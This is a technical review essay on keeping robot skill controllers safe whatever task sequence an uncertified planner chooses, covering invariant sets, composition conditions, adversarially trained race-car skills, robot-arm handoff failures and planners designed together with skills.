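# Low-level controllers that stay safe whatever tasks a planner chooses

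## Safe skills under a planner that nobody has certified

Robots and other automated machines commonly have two layers of control. The lower layer is a collection of skills, which are controllers that each carry out one task, such as driving along a corridor or picking up a part, and have known conditions for starting and finishing. The upper layer is a planner, which chooses the next task. *Safety by Invariance, Liveness through Refinement* (Takayama, Iovine and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual industrial form, in which an optimising program computes targets at regular intervals and simple feedback loops follow them. In robots the arrangement is looser. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) describes a planner that picks a skill, checks whether it had its intended effect, and picks again, while the skill corrects the robot's movement much more often than the planner chooses.

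Engineers can vouch for a skill far more fully than for the planner. A skill has a narrow job, so they can test it across its whole range or prove properties of it. The planner is now often a learned model, such as a language model that turns a spoken request into a list of tasks, and nobody can test every list it might produce. The design question is whether engineers can build the skills so that no choice of tasks leads to harm. If they can, the system has a worst-case guarantee, a safety claim that holds for every task sequence (every order of calls to the skills) the planner can issue. Where such a guarantee is unavailable or impractical, the safety claim depends on a planner assumption, a condition that the planner's behavior is assumed to meet.

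### Tasks, sets and contracts

Much of what a skill does is a reach-avoid task, which means bringing the system into a target set of states without entering a forbidden set on the way. A state includes everything needed to predict the motion, so a vehicle's state includes its speed and heading as well as its position. *Neural Backward Reach-Avoid Tubes with MPC Supervision for High-Dimensional Systems* (2026) considers a spacecraft that has to dock with a satellite. The target set specifies position, velocity, attitude and rate of rotation, each within a tolerance. The forbidden set is the satellite's body plus a safety margin, which complicates the task because the docking port is on the satellite. *Temporal Difference Learning of Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Value Functions* (2026) defines the reach-avoid set as all the states from which the system can reach the target while avoiding the forbidden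 set, so no controller can complete the task from a state outside it.

A controller can obey every safety rule now and still be unsafe, because it may already be unable to avoid breaking one. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving towards it at 100 miles an hour. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) calculates that a robot that approaches a wall at speed v and can decelerate at up to a needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop, so it can't avoid a collision if it is any closer than that.

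An invariant set excludes such states. It is a set of states that the controller can keep the system inside forever, under any permitted disturbance or command. For the car, the combinations of speed and distance that leave at least v²/(2a) of road form an invariant set, because full braking keeps the car in it.

The third notion, the assume-guarantee contract, comes from computer science. It states what a component delivers if its surroundings behave as specified. Takayama and colleagues write it as a pair (A, G), where A is a set of input signals and G is a set of joint histories of input and state. The component satisfies the contract if, for every input w and resulting trajectory x, w ∈ A implies (w, x) ∈ G. The contract guarantees nothing for inputs outside A, so for a skill under an uncertified planner, A is the part to check first. If A contains every command the planner can send,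 the guarantee is worst-case with respect to the planner. Otherwise, the guarantee relies on a planner assumption, stated or not, that the planner won't send the commands A leaves out.

### Why safe skills fail in sequence

*Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) examines whether controllers that are each certified as safe remain safe when they run one after another. In general they do not, because a proof about one controller covers only the states that controller is supposed to start from, and the previous controller determines where it actually starts.

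Jothimurugan, Hsu and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Subtask Learning for Compositional Generalization*, ran into this with a simulated model race car that has one skill for each kind of track segment. If the only aim in training is to reach the end of the segment, the car turns up at the next segment in states that the next skill never saw in training. It can arrive close to a wall and pointing at it. The first skill has then done its job without a collision, and the second inherits a car that is hard to save. The same paper has a household version, a robot that cooks competently and leaves the kitchen too dirty for its cleaning skill. (Their remedy is to train the skills against an adversary that picks the tasks.)

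In *Rapid On-Robot Learning for Dynamic Manipulation Skills*, which describes a juggling robot, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out that a throw can respect every limit on the arm and still leave a joint moving towards its end stop too fast to brake in time. When they removed their safeguard in a retrospective calculation, the robot's task-level planner chose such states.

Conditions weaker than a worst-case guarantee are common in robotics, but they can depend on what the planner does. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) calls a plan feasible only if the states in which each skill ends overlap with the states in which the next can begin. Some overlap is enough there because the planner steers each skill into it, but skills that must stay safe under any planner cannot rely on that. *Demonstration-Free Skill Composition for Navigation and Manipulation* (2026)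 trains each skill from states in which its predecessor succeeded. This prepares the skills for one order of tasks, and a planner that changes the order makes them start from states they were not trained on.

Averages do not help much either. *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* models failure as a series of independent trials, one at each handoff between skills. If each handoff succeeds 99% of the time, a run of 100 handoffs succeeds about 37% of the time. Independence is also an assumption about the planner, because a planner that often chose the worst pairing of skills would fail far more often than the average suggests.

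### The composition condition

The remedy is well known when the plan is fixed in advance. In *Funnel Libraries for Real-Time Robust Feedback Motion Planning* (2016), Majumdar and Tedrake describe a skill as a funnel that takes in one range of states and outputs another. Two funnels can be chained if the outlet of the first lies inside the inlet of the second, an idea they trace to Burridge and colleagues (1999). The pair is then itself a funnel, so more skills can be added in the same way.

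If a planner can put any skill after any other, every skill's outlet must lie inside every skill's inlet. In *Compositional Learning and Verification of Neural Network Controllers*, Ivanov, Jothimurugan and colleagues (2021) apply this condition to a model car and five kinds of track segment. Each skill must take the car safely from its segment's start region to its end region, and each end region must lead into the start region of any segment that could follow. With five skills, there are 25 handoffs to check. If all the skills and handoffs pass, the car safely completes any track built from the five kinds of segment.

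It is often simpler to look for a single set W of states such that, from each state in W, every task on the menu runs safely and ends in W. This composition condition needs one check for each skill instead of one for each pair. Safety then follows by induction. The system starts in W and is back in W when any task the planner chooses ends, so the planner makes its next choice from W too. This holds whatever the planner's reasons for choosing a task. During a task the system may leave W, as long as it stays out of the forbidden set, so W is invariant only at the handoffs between tasks.

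Lee and colleagues built a stricter version of W for their juggler, called the mutually reachable set. It is a set of arm states (joint positions, velocities and accelerations) in which a movement within the physical limits can connect any two states in either direction. The robot keeps adjusting its throws as it learns, so nobody knows the sequence of states in advance, but a feasible movement always exists if the software picks every target from the set. The exact set is intractable to compute, so the team used an inner approximation with flat faces, which may omit some usable states but contains none from outside the exact set.

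### Computing W by deletion

W can be found by starting with the set of all safe states, W₀, and repeatedly deleting states. A state in Wₖ stays in Wₖ₊₁ if, for every task on the menu, every possible run of the skill from that state avoids the forbidden set and ends in Wₖ. The possible runs include those with disturbances such as wind or a heavier load. The first pass deletes the states from which some task can fail. Each later pass extends the check by one more task, deleting the remaining states from which some task can end in a state that the previous pass removed. When a pass deletes nothing, the remaining set is W.

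If the number of states is finite, the deletions must stop, because each pass before the last removes at least one state. The result is also the largest set that meets the condition. If V is any other set that meets it, every task started in V ends in V, so no pass removes a member of V, and V lies inside the final W. *Real-Time Synthesis of Robust Controlled Invariant Sets for Monotone Systems* (Sonmez, Khaled and colleagues, 2026) proves the corresponding result for controllers that choose an action at each time step. On a continuum of states, the deletions may never finish. *The Maximal Robust Positively Invariant Set for Linear Difference Inclusions* (2026) handles that case, for one class of linear systems, by taking the states that survive every pass.

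*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a survey in *Communications of the ACM*, frames the same computation as a game, working outward from the unsafe states. It marks those states, then keeps marking any state from which the opponent can force the system into a marked one, until there are no more to add. The opponent in the survey is the environment, including wind, but here it also includes the planner.

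The number of states makes the computation demanding. A grid with N steps along each of d quantities has Nᵈ cells, so the docking spacecraft, with 13 quantities, needs N¹³. Sonmez and colleagues handle large grids in three dimensions by exploiting order. When one car follows another, if a state is safe then so is the same state with a larger gap or a lower speed, so the program only needs to store a threshold for each column of the grid. It handles a billion cells in under 50 milliseconds and 10¹⁴ in under two minutes.

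For learned skills, the search can also begin with small boxes around the initial states. Ivanov and colleagues simulate the skills and enlarge a box whenever a run ends outside it. The search fails if a box would have to include a state known to lead to a crash. If it succeeds, a verification program must still confirm the boxes, because simulation can miss a bad run.

Deleting states can leave W empty, which means that the skills and the menu of tasks are incompatible. Engineers can then redesign a skill so that it ends in a better state, or remove tasks from the menu. Because the condition must hold for every task on the menu, removing one can enlarge W but never shrink it. The menu can also depend on the state. The safe menu is the set of tasks that the system will accept from the planner in a given state, so it can exclude a task that is dangerous at high speed only when the system is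 moving fast.

The other way to enlarge W is to add a recovery skill, a controller that can bring the system to a safe condition from every state the system is allowed to enter. The machine has to call this skill automatically, because the planner might never choose it from its menu. A state outside W then becomes acceptable if the recovery skill can take the system safely from there into W while the planner's requests wait. *Temporal Difference Learning of Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Value Functions* notes the general fact that the states from which a system can safely reach an invariant set themselves form an invariant set, typically a larger one. In practice, a small W is often enough to start with. Hobbs and colleagues note that small invariant sets are much easier to find than large ones, so they start from small ones and use a backup controller to extend the safe region.

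### A delivery robot and its junctions

Take a robot that delivers parcels along a street with a junction every 20 m. It can speed up or brake at 1 m/s², and it must not turn at more than 2 m/s. The menu has two tasks, straight on and turn, and the planner may order a turn as late as 6 m before the junction. What matters is the robot's speed v at that 6 m point. It can slow to 2 m/s in time if

v² ≤ 2² + 2·1·6 = 16,

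that is, if it arrives at 4 m/s or less.

Suppose the straight-on skill speeds up to 6 m/s and holds that speed. The first pass deletes every speed above 4 m/s, because a turn fails from there. The second pass deletes all the remaining speeds, because going straight on from any of them brings the robot to the next decision point at 6 m/s. W is then empty, even though each skill works on its own: straight on hits nothing, and the turn succeeds from any speed up to 4 m/s. If the engineers cap the cruising speed at 4 m/s, the second pass deletes nothing and W is the range from 0 to 4 m/s. The safety guarantee then holds whatever the planner chooses, but the robot takes 250 seconds to cover a kilometre of straight road, compared with about 167 seconds at 6 m/s.

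A recovery skill enlarges this W. Suppose a slope has brought the robot to the decision point at 7 m/s. If the robot is allowed to refuse a turn there and brake while going straight, it slows to 4 m/s after (7² − 4²)/2 = 16.5 m, before the next decision point. This works within one block from any speed up to about 7.5 m/s.

Now suppose the planner guarantees 16 m of notice before a turn. The square of the maximum cruising speed becomes 2² + 2·1·16 = 36, so the robot may cruise at 6 m/s and cover the kilometre in 167 seconds, a third less time than before. That saving depends entirely on the guarantee. If the planner violates it and commands a turn only 6 m ahead, the robot brakes as hard as it can but still enters the turn at √(36 − 12), or about 4.9 m/s. Sideways force grows with the square of speed, so the force is six times the limit.

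Two other designs also cruise at 6 m/s. One removes turns from the skills the planner can choose. The planner then can't send the robot into a corner too fast, but it also can't get a parcel to a side street. This design is reasonable for a shuttle but useless for most deliveries.

In the other design, the robot checks whether the planner has given enough notice of a turn. At 6 m/s, it needs 16 m to slow down for one. If the order arrives later than that, the robot ignores it and continues straight. The robot can therefore travel at full speed, and a late order only makes it miss the turn, with another junction 20 m further along. Where continuing straight is always safe, this is plainly better than relying on the planner to give enough notice, because the check changes nothing when orders arrive on time.

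But this depends on carrying on always being safe. If the street can end at a wall, the robot needs a different fallback, which is to stop. Stopping from 6 m/s takes 18 m, so the robot would have to start braking 18 m before the wall unless it already had an order to turn.

### Safety and completion

If the planner orders every turn too late, the robot that checks how much notice it gets will drive straight on forever and never deliver the parcel. Its safety guarantee still holds, but it has no completion guarantee, which would ensure that it finishes the task.

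Computer scientists similarly distinguish safety from liveness, a classification that Takayama and colleagues credit to Leslie Lamport. A safety property requires that something bad never happens, so a finite stretch of behaviour is enough to violate it permanently. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, and no finite stretch can violate it because the good thing might still happen later. "Deliver within 30 minutes" is formally a safety property, because it is permanently violated if the deadline passes without a delivery. For practical purposes here, it is still a claim about completion, since missing the deadline need not hurt anyone.

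The composition condition requires each task to end, so a system that meets it will finish any finite list of tasks it accepts. The list need not achieve anything, since a planner can send the robot round one block indefinitely without ever leaving W. If harm is the only concern, engineers can relax the condition and let a skill stay safe forever without finishing, for instance by parking. Lee and colleagues make a similar distinction between safety and completion for their juggling robot, which may drop balls but must not damage itself. Their mutually reachable set ensures that a permissible movement to the next catch exists, but not that the arm will get there before the ball does.

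### What the planner is able to do

Which task sequences the planner can issue depends on the interface between the layers. In the mildest case, the planner chooses the next task only when the current one finishes. This is the only power Jothimurugan and colleagues give their adversary. The composition condition stated above fits this case exactly, since it constrains the system only at the ends of tasks.

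If a planner can interrupt tasks, skills must meet a stronger condition, because any state along the way may become the start of another skill. For example, suppose the planner for the robot with the 16 m promise orders a turn 16 m ahead, and the robot starts to brake from 6 m/s. When the robot is 10 m from the turn and moving at 4.9 m/s, the planner cancels the order and the robot speeds up again. At 6 m, the planner restores the order. The robot has reached about 5.7 m/s by then and enters the turn at about 4.5 m/s, even though the planner gave the promised 16 m of notice. To prevent this, engineers can forbid cancellation once braking has begun, or require that every state a skill passes through, not just the last, be a safe start for every other task.

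A planner may also have the power to give the lower layer false information, and a designer can easily grant this power by accident. The robot that checks its notice compares the distance to the junction with the 16 m it needs. If that distance comes from the planner's map and the map is wrong, the robot can accept a turn it should refuse. The same problem arises when a skill relies on the planner to identify the parcel or the kind of corner ahead. For a worst-case guarantee against false information, the lower layer must itself measure everything its safety depends on.

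A guarantee with "no assumptions on the planner" still depends on assumptions about everything else. The figure of 4 m/s is valid only if the brakes deliver 1 m/s². On a wet street that allows only 0.8 m/s², the robot enters the turn at about 2.5 m/s even though the planner has done nothing wrong. Hobbs and colleagues state the general rule that guarantees derived from a model are invalid when the real system deviates significantly from that model. Engineers can widen the model to include weaker braking, but this makes W smaller.

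Sensors raise the same difficulty. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) describes a model-car controller that can drive any sequence of track segments because it finishes each one pointing straight ahead. This result assumes that the controller always receives the car's true state, which the learned perception system cannot guarantee. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* observes that assuming sensors never fail is too optimistic, while assuming they always fail is too pessimistic to give a useful result. The survey's compromise is to assign probabilities to failures and bound the risk over a limited period, such as a mission, which gives a weaker assurance than a worst-case guarantee.

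Last, somebody has to write the menu and the forbidden set, and the proof takes both as given. If the robot's forbidden set contains only collisions, leaving a parcel of medicine at the wrong door counts as safe, and a planner can order the robot to do so from any state in W.

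## A model race car trained for every possible track

Computing W assumes that the skills are fixed. Jothimurugan and colleagues instead let an adversary choose the task sequence while the skills are still being trained. They use reinforcement learning, in which a controller learns by trial and error to earn a higher numerical reward.

The race car is a simulated F1/10th, a small autonomous racer. Its tracks consist of five kinds of segment: straight, left, right, sharp left and sharp right. The car's state is its position, speed and heading. The skills receive 1,081 readings from a laser range sensor rather than the state itself, and output a throttle and a steering command. When the car reaches the exit of a segment, the software switches to the next skill and measures position and heading relative to the new segment.

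At each step in a segment, the skill's reward is

R = −‖s′ − c‖² + B·1[s′ ∈ F],

where s′ is the car's new state, c is the centre of the exit, F is the exit region and B is a bonus for reaching it. The reward favours getting to the exit quickly, and nothing in it concerns the segment after that, which is why the car can finish facing a wall.

More varied training can prepare the next skill for some unfamiliar starting states. Any controller would struggle from certain others, so the earlier skill has to avoid ending in them. Ivanov and colleagues handcrafted rewards to keep the car away from such endings. Jothimurugan and colleagues say that skills trained this way generalise well, but that handcrafting the rewards takes a lot of human time and expertise.

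### A game between the skills and the track

Write Π for the set of skills and τ for a task sequence. The objective is to choose Π to maximise

J(Π) = inf_τ E[ Σₜ γᵗ Rₜ ].

The expectation E averages over chance events in a run. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The infimum picks out the sequence on which the skills do worst. If B is large enough, a run with more completed segments has a higher total reward, so raising J means getting further round the worst track.

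Nobody can try every track, since a track of 25 segments, each one of five kinds, can be laid out in about 3 × 10¹⁷ ways. Jothimurugan and colleagues turn the problem into a two-player zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. One player controls the car inside each segment. The other, the adversary, only chooses the next segment each time the car reaches an exit. It cannot push the car, corrupt the sensor readings or change a segment while the car is in it.

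The value of this game is a lower bound on J, so skills score at least as well on every fixed track as they do in the game. This holds because the adversary can always commit to a fixed sequence. It can also wait to see how the car finishes a segment before choosing the next one, which can make the game harder than any fixed track. Suppose a skill finishes on the left side of the exit half the time and on the right side otherwise, and that right turns fail from the left side and left turns fail from the right. The car then fails at that handoff half the time on a fixed track, but every time against an adversary that sees where it finished.

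For a robot under an uncertified planner, the game's value is more relevant than J. A racetrack is fixed before the race starts, but a planner usually sees how one task ended before it chooses the next. J covers only sequences fixed in advance, so a planner that reacts to the robot's state could make the robot perform worse than J.

### The value of an ending

Let V(s, σ) be the expected discounted reward from state s in segment σ when both players play their best. Inside a segment, the usual rule of reinforcement learning applies: the value is that of the best action, counting its immediate reward and the discounted value of the state it leads to. When the car reaches the exit, the method uses

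V(s, σ) = min_σ′ Σ_s′ T(s′ | s) V(s′, σ′),

where T converts the final state of one segment into the starting state of the next, and the minimum runs over every segment that could follow. An ending is worth only as much as it would be worth if the hardest next segment came up.

Suppose a robot can leave a room by the left half of a doorway or by the middle. From the left half, its expected reward is 10 if the next task is a left turn and 3 if it is a right turn. From the middle, it is 6 in both cases. If both turns are equally likely, the left half is worth 6.5 on average, so a skill trained for the average would choose it. A skill trained for the minimum learns to leave by the middle, because the minimum is 6 there and 3 from the left half. For the race car, the same rule favours finishing a segment pointing straight along the next one.

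If there are finitely many states and actions, a program can apply the two rules to every state repeatedly. Jothimurugan and colleagues prove that the values converge to the true values of the game from any initial guess, because each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ. They also give a version that learns from experience and needs to know T, but not how the car responds to its controls. This version converges with probability 1 if the program keeps updating every combination of state, segment and action and reduces the size of the updates at a suitable rate.

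An asynchronous version of the method trains the skills in parallel. The program holds its current estimate of V fixed and ends each practice run at the exit, where it adds the worst-case value of the final state to the skill's reward. Training each skill is then an ordinary one-player problem, independent of the other skills, so each can run on its own machine. After each round, the program recalculates the values of the final states and training resumes. In finite problems this also converges, even if each skill gets only a fixed number of updates per round.

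The car's state varies continuously, so the values do not fit in a table. The team therefore adapted soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm in which some neural networks choose actions and others estimate values, into ROSAC and an asynchronous counterpart, AROSAC. ROSAC usually assigns the next segment with the lowest estimated value, but occasionally chooses at random so that training covers the others. AROSAC pools the states in which all the skills finish and starts every skill's later practice runs from that pool. Neither trains a separate adversary. AROSAC prepares skills for every order, whereas skill chaining prepares them for the routes to one goal. The survey *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025) describes chaining as learning skills backwards from the goal, with each one aiming for the region where another can start.

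### Tests in rooms and on tracks

Jothimurugan and colleagues tested the skills on the car and on a simpler problem, in which a point-like robot starts in a room with L-shaped walls and three exits, each leading to an identical room. The tests used sequences of up to 5 rooms for the robot and up to 25 segments for the car. One adversary picked tasks at random. The other used Monte Carlo tree search, which tries many sequences and concentrates on the promising ones, and it scored a point whenever it found a task that the skill could not finish in time.

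ROSAC and AROSAC outperformed all four baselines against both adversaries, and ROSAC did better than AROSAC. The paper plots the success rates, averaged over 10 training runs for the rooms and 5 for the car, but gives no percentages.

The most informative baseline is DAGGER. Like AROSAC, it has skills practice from states in which other skills finished, and it is nearly the same otherwise, but it trains each skill only to complete its own segment. It failed on long sequences. In the rooms, its robot sometimes left by the left half of an exit, from which the right exit of the next room is hard to reach. Evidently the skills needed to learn to finish in good states for the next skill, as well as to practice from awkward starting states. The NAIVE baseline, which resembles the training used by Ivanov and colleagues, starts its practice runs from a hand-designed set of states and failed on long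 sequences for much the same reason.

The other two baselines, MADDPG and PAIRED, do have an adversary. MADDPG, a general algorithm for games with several players, trains a separate network for the adversary, so each player faces an opponent that keeps changing, and training was unstable. PAIRED trains an adversary to generate tasks, but it was not designed for long sequences of subtasks, and it learns less from each trial.

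In one test, the team had ROSAC practise on randomly chosen rooms instead of the ones that looked hardest. It still learned good skills but needed more practice. This version kept the minimum in its value estimates, so it's probable that most of the robustness comes from that and that choosing hard rooms mainly speeds up learning.

The random adversary was about as damaging as the tree search. Jothimurugan and colleagues explain that with so few tasks, random choice often produces difficult combinations. Simple counting supports this explanation. Of the 243 possible sequences of five rooms, 99 (41%) contain a left followed immediately by a right. A random track of 25 car segments contains any given pair of different segments, in a given order, about 64% of the time.

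This similarity is unlikely to hold for larger menus. With 50 skills, a given pair would appear in only about 1% of random sequences of length 25. Evidence from walking robots also suggests that deliberate search finds failures that ordinary testing misses. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, attacked learned controllers for four-legged robots with carefully designed sequences of small perturbations, and even state-of-the-art controllers with a record of robustness failed badly. So a planner that calls skills at random for a week is a weak test of a large skill library.

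### Robot arms have the same problem

Recent experiments with robot arms show how much separate training can reduce success. Zhang, Xiang and Chen (2026), in *VLAs Execute, Code Recovers*, used a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. In simulation, its skills succeeded 98.0% of the time when run alone. When one skill ran directly after another, success fell to 14.2% across 64 ordered pairs and 640 handoffs. Returning the arm to its starting posture between skills raised success to 82.8%.

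To find the cause of the remaining failures, Zhang and colleagues replayed the same handoffs, changing one thing at a time. Hiding the displaced objects from the camera while leaving them in place made no significant difference. Moving the objects back raised success to 92.8% and cut collisions from 17.8% to 2.0%. The arm was repeating its usual sweep and hitting whatever the previous skill had left in the way. For instance, with the middle drawer open, it failed to push a plate across the table in all ten attempts, although other skills worked well in front of the same drawer.

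*Diagnosing and Recovering from Observation-Space Shift at Long-Horizon Skill Seams* (Wagh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) studied chains of three skills. Success fell from 88.5% after one skill to 34.3% after two and 7.6% after three. These figures are not typical, because the researchers selected the ten worst chains in their benchmark. Still, the skills succeeded 79% of the time on average when run alone, and three independent attempts at that rate would all succeed about 49% of the time. When the researchers used the simulator to restore the scene exactly, the full chains succeeded 51.8% of the time, so the changes that earlier skills left in the scene account for nearly all of the loss. Resetting the arm made little difference here, because the simulation already did that between skills. *Long-VLA* (2025) reports the same pattern on another benchmark, where subtasks succeed less often in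 a continuous run than when each starts afresh.

An open drawer is a harder problem than a car left facing a wall. The car can finish its segment facing another way, but a skill for opening a drawer has to leave the drawer open, so the next skill must learn to reach around it. AROSAC-style training could in principle teach this, since every skill practises from the states that the others leave behind. But the number of such states grows quickly when each task rearranges the scene, and none of these robot-arm studies tried this kind of training.

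Zhang and colleagues kept the skills unchanged but added a check before each one. They recorded the space that the arm sweeps through during a skill's successful runs, then tested whether anything left behind lay in that space. If a drawer was in the way, a short conventional program closed it. This worked 98.6% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the learned model was told to close the drawer. With checks and repairs, success at the handoffs rose from 82.8% to 92.3%, close to what restoring the scene achieved. Wagh and colleagues point out that such repairs can undo preparation for the next task, as when the robot closes a drawer that it next has to put something in.

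### How far the guarantee reaches

In the finite case, the method converges to the best achievable worst case, which may still be bad. If no controller can take a sharp left straight after a sharp right, the optimal skills will fail there too. The neural-network versions have no convergence proof and are supported only by trials. ROSAC's adversary also relies on the same value estimates it is supposed to challenge, so if the networks overrate a bad ending, only the occasional random choice is likely to expose the mistake.

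The objective is also an expected reward, so maximising it can favour skills that crash. Suppose each completed segment earns 1 point, and a point earned after n steps counts as 0.99ⁿ. A careful car takes 30 steps per segment and never crashes. A fast car takes 20 steps but has a 5% chance of crashing in each segment, which ends its run. On an endless track, the careful car scores about 2.8 and the fast one about 3.5, so training would favour the fast car, although it has a 72% chance of crashing within 25 segments. The reward in the paper has no separate penalty for hitting a wall. Adding a large one would discourage crashes but wouldn't set a limit on how often they happen.

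Shabadi and Alur (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive Agent Compositions*, measure harm more directly. (Rajeev Alur also co-wrote the race-car paper.) In their drone example, the loss of a run depends on the drone's closest approach to an obstacle, so flying safely the rest of the time doesn't offset a near miss. They estimate the level that the loss stays below with a chosen probability, such as 99%. Their program then selects the route through the rooms with the lowest such level, so the method relies on a planner that chooses the safest route. With an uncertified planner, the relevant figure would be the risk of the most dangerous route.

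The adversary can't interrupt a task or call the wrong skill. In the car problem, when it chooses a left turn, the car gets a left-hand bend and runs the left-turn skill. A planner on a real vehicle might misread the road and call the left-turn skill on a right-hand bend, and the training doesn't prepare the car for that. The rooms problem is closer to ordinary planning, because choosing an exit changes only the task, not the walls.

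### Realistic tracks and assumed planners

Jothimurugan and colleagues mention that designers can limit the adversary to realistic tracks by giving it a shorter list of next segments to choose from when it picks practice tasks. For the skills to benefit fully, the value update must also take its minimum over the shorter list. The value of an end state can then only rise or stay the same, and a skill may finish in a faster or more convenient state because it no longer has to prepare for the excluded segments.

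Whether this weakens the guarantee depends on what enforces the list. If nobody can physically build the excluded sequences, leaving them out does not weaken the guarantee. But suppose the same skills go into a delivery vehicle whose planner can request any manoeuvre. If training left out a sharp left after a sharp right because sensible routes never include one, the skills are prepared only for a planner that never requests one. This assumption about the planner is easy to miss because it appears only as a setting in the training program. The designers can remove it by having the lower layer refuse the excluded requests, which turns the list into a safe menu. The training then has to cover whatever the vehicle does after a refusal.

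### A bound for any order

The closest later work to a worst-case guarantee for such a car is *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, of which Alur is also an author. It does not train skills. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* takes a simplified car that moves on a grid and bounds the probability that it hits a wall or runs out of time. The bound uses a probabilistic form of the composition condition. Let φ be a condition on the probability distribution of the car's state, such as "at least 90% likely to be centred and facing forwards". If every kind of segment, started from any distribution that satisfies φ, fails with probability at most ε and otherwise leaves the car in a distribution that satisfies φ, then k segments in any order fail with probability at most

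1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ.

The formula resembles the one for independent trials, but it doesn't assume independence, because φ limits what one segment can pass on to the next. Long tracks require a very low failure rate per segment. With ε at 1%, the bound for 25 segments is 22%, and to get it below 1%, each segment must fail no more than about 0.04% of the time.

The calculated risk of failure depends heavily on the order of a track's segments. From a good start, the car fails with a probability of up to 6.9% on four right turns and up to 33.8% on four left turns. On a right turn, two straights and another right, it fails up to 6.0% of the time, but that limit rises to 51.4% if the last turn is a left. That final left is therefore far more dangerous than the first of four lefts, because of the state the car is in when it gets there.

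Even this bound covers only planners that choose the sequence without looking at the car, because φ describes what is likely on average over many runs. A planner that waits until the car is badly placed and then orders a left turn can push the failure rate above the bound. To cover that planner, ε has to be the failure probability from the worst possible state, which the paper notes may be too high to be useful.

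## Rooms and routes where the planner is designed together with the skills

Preparing skills for every possible order has a drawback even when it works. The race car finishes each segment in a position that suits the hardest possible next turn, even on tracks without that turn. If the same engineers also design the planner, they can drop many of these precautions. Two skills that are dangerous in sequence can both stay in the library, because the planner they build will never choose that sequence.

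Delgrange, Avni and colleagues (2025), in *Composing Reinforcement Learning Policies, with Formal Guarantees*, design the planner and skills together for robots that cross a building room by room. Their running example is a warehouse robot that delivers a package among forklifts, workers and other robots. Engineers can easily map the rooms, but they can't model everything that moves inside them. The method therefore trains the skills inside each room by reinforcement learning. It then computes the planner from the map by reactive synthesis, which constructs a controller that satisfies a logical specification in a given model.

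### A skill for each exit

Each skill has a reach-avoid task, which is to get the robot out of the skill's room by a particular exit without entering a bad state. The planner picks an exit when the robot enters a room, and the skill runs until the robot leaves, possibly by the wrong exit.

One of the paper's examples is a room with two entrances. If the robot enters by one, the skill for the right-hand exit leads to a bad state, so the planner must choose the upper exit. If it enters by the other, the right-hand exit is the correct choice. Under the composition condition, this skill couldn't be used until somebody retrained it. Here the planner only has to store which entrance the robot used. Delgrange and colleagues prove that, for a fixed set of skills, the best planner never needs to store more than that.

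To compare exits, the planner needs to know how well each skill does from each entrance. Nobody can calculate this directly, because the skills are neural networks and the rooms have unknown dynamics. The training program therefore learns a small finite model of the room along with the skill, and calculates the skill's value in the model. The value is a discounted probability of success, in which a success after n steps counts γⁿ. If V is the true value at the start of a run and V̄ is the value in the model, then

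|V − V̄| ≤ L / (p(1 − γ)).

L is the model's average error in predicting the next state, on a scale from 0 to 1, and 1/p is the average length of a practice run. L is unknown too, so the program estimates it from simulated steps. The resulting bound is "probably approximately correct", meaning that with probability at least 1 − δ, the true L is less than the estimate plus ε. With the paper's settings of ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, about 15,000 steps are enough.

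The planner is then the solution to a much smaller problem, whose states are the entrances the robot can come through and whose actions are the exits. The chance of getting from one entrance to the next is the value of the skill in between. Multiplying these values along a route gives the discounted probability of completing it, since two rooms that take three steps each contribute γ³ · γ³ = γ⁶. The problem grows with the map, not with the size of the rooms.

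A further theorem extends the single-room bounds to the whole task if training in each room covers the states the robot visits on its real routes. This condition needs care because training runs may start anywhere in a room, while on a real route the robot always comes in at an entrance. The extended bound also averages the rooms' model errors, weighted by how often the planner sends the robot through each room, so it is specific to this planner. If engineers replace the planner with a language model, they have to check the coverage condition and the average again.

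### Tests in a grid and in Doom

Delgrange and colleagues tested the method in a grid world and in the video game Doom, where the robot receives only the game's picture and a few readings, such as its speed and health. In both, adversaries roam between the rooms. A standard reinforcement learner trained on the whole nine-room grid struggled to learn the task. The new method needed only four skills, one for each direction, and used them in every room. The team reused these skills in larger or more crowded worlds without retraining them.

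| World | Rooms | Adversaries | Life points | Reached the goal | Predicted value | Measured value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 9 | 11 | 1 | 55% | 0.138 | 0.075 |
| Grid | 9 | 11 | 3 | 70% | 0.434 | 0.010 |
| Grid | 25 | 23 | 3 | 49% | 0.176 | 0.008 |
| Grid | 25 | 23 | 5 | 57% | 0.346 | 0.008 |
| Grid | 49 | 47 | 7 | 3% | 0.004 | 0.000006 |
| Doom | 8 | 8 | – | 89% | 0.242 | 0.234 |
| Doom | 8 | 14 | – | 78% | 0.165 | 0.167 |
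| Doom | 8 | 20 | – | 39% | 0.087 | 0.069 |

The predictions are good in Doom but not in the grid. The predicted and measured values estimate the same quantity, yet in the second row of the grid results they differ by a factor of 43. Delgrange and colleagues call the grid predictions consistent with the results because they fall between the measured value and the undiscounted success rate. With γ at 0.99, the predicted value of 0.434 corresponds to reaching the goal in about 83 steps if success is certain, and fewer if it isn't. The measured value of 0.010, with 70% success, corresponds to about 420 steps. Journeys in the model seem to be much shorter than the robot's actual journeys.

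The formal bounds are too loose to be informative here. The measured bounds on L run from 0.32 to 0.48 in Doom and from 0.48 to 0.78 in the grid. At this discount factor, the theorem multiplies L by at least 100, so even the smallest bound gives only a guarantee that the true value is within 32 of the prediction, when both must lie between 0 and 1. Guaranteeing an error below 0.1 would require an L of about 0.001 or less. More training may not achieve that, because L is estimated as one minus the average probability that the model gave to what happened. A perfect model of a fair coin would score 0.5, so even the best model will score badly in any world with randomly moving adversaries. The theorems show that the approach is sound in principle, but the evidence for these particular controllers comes from the test runs.

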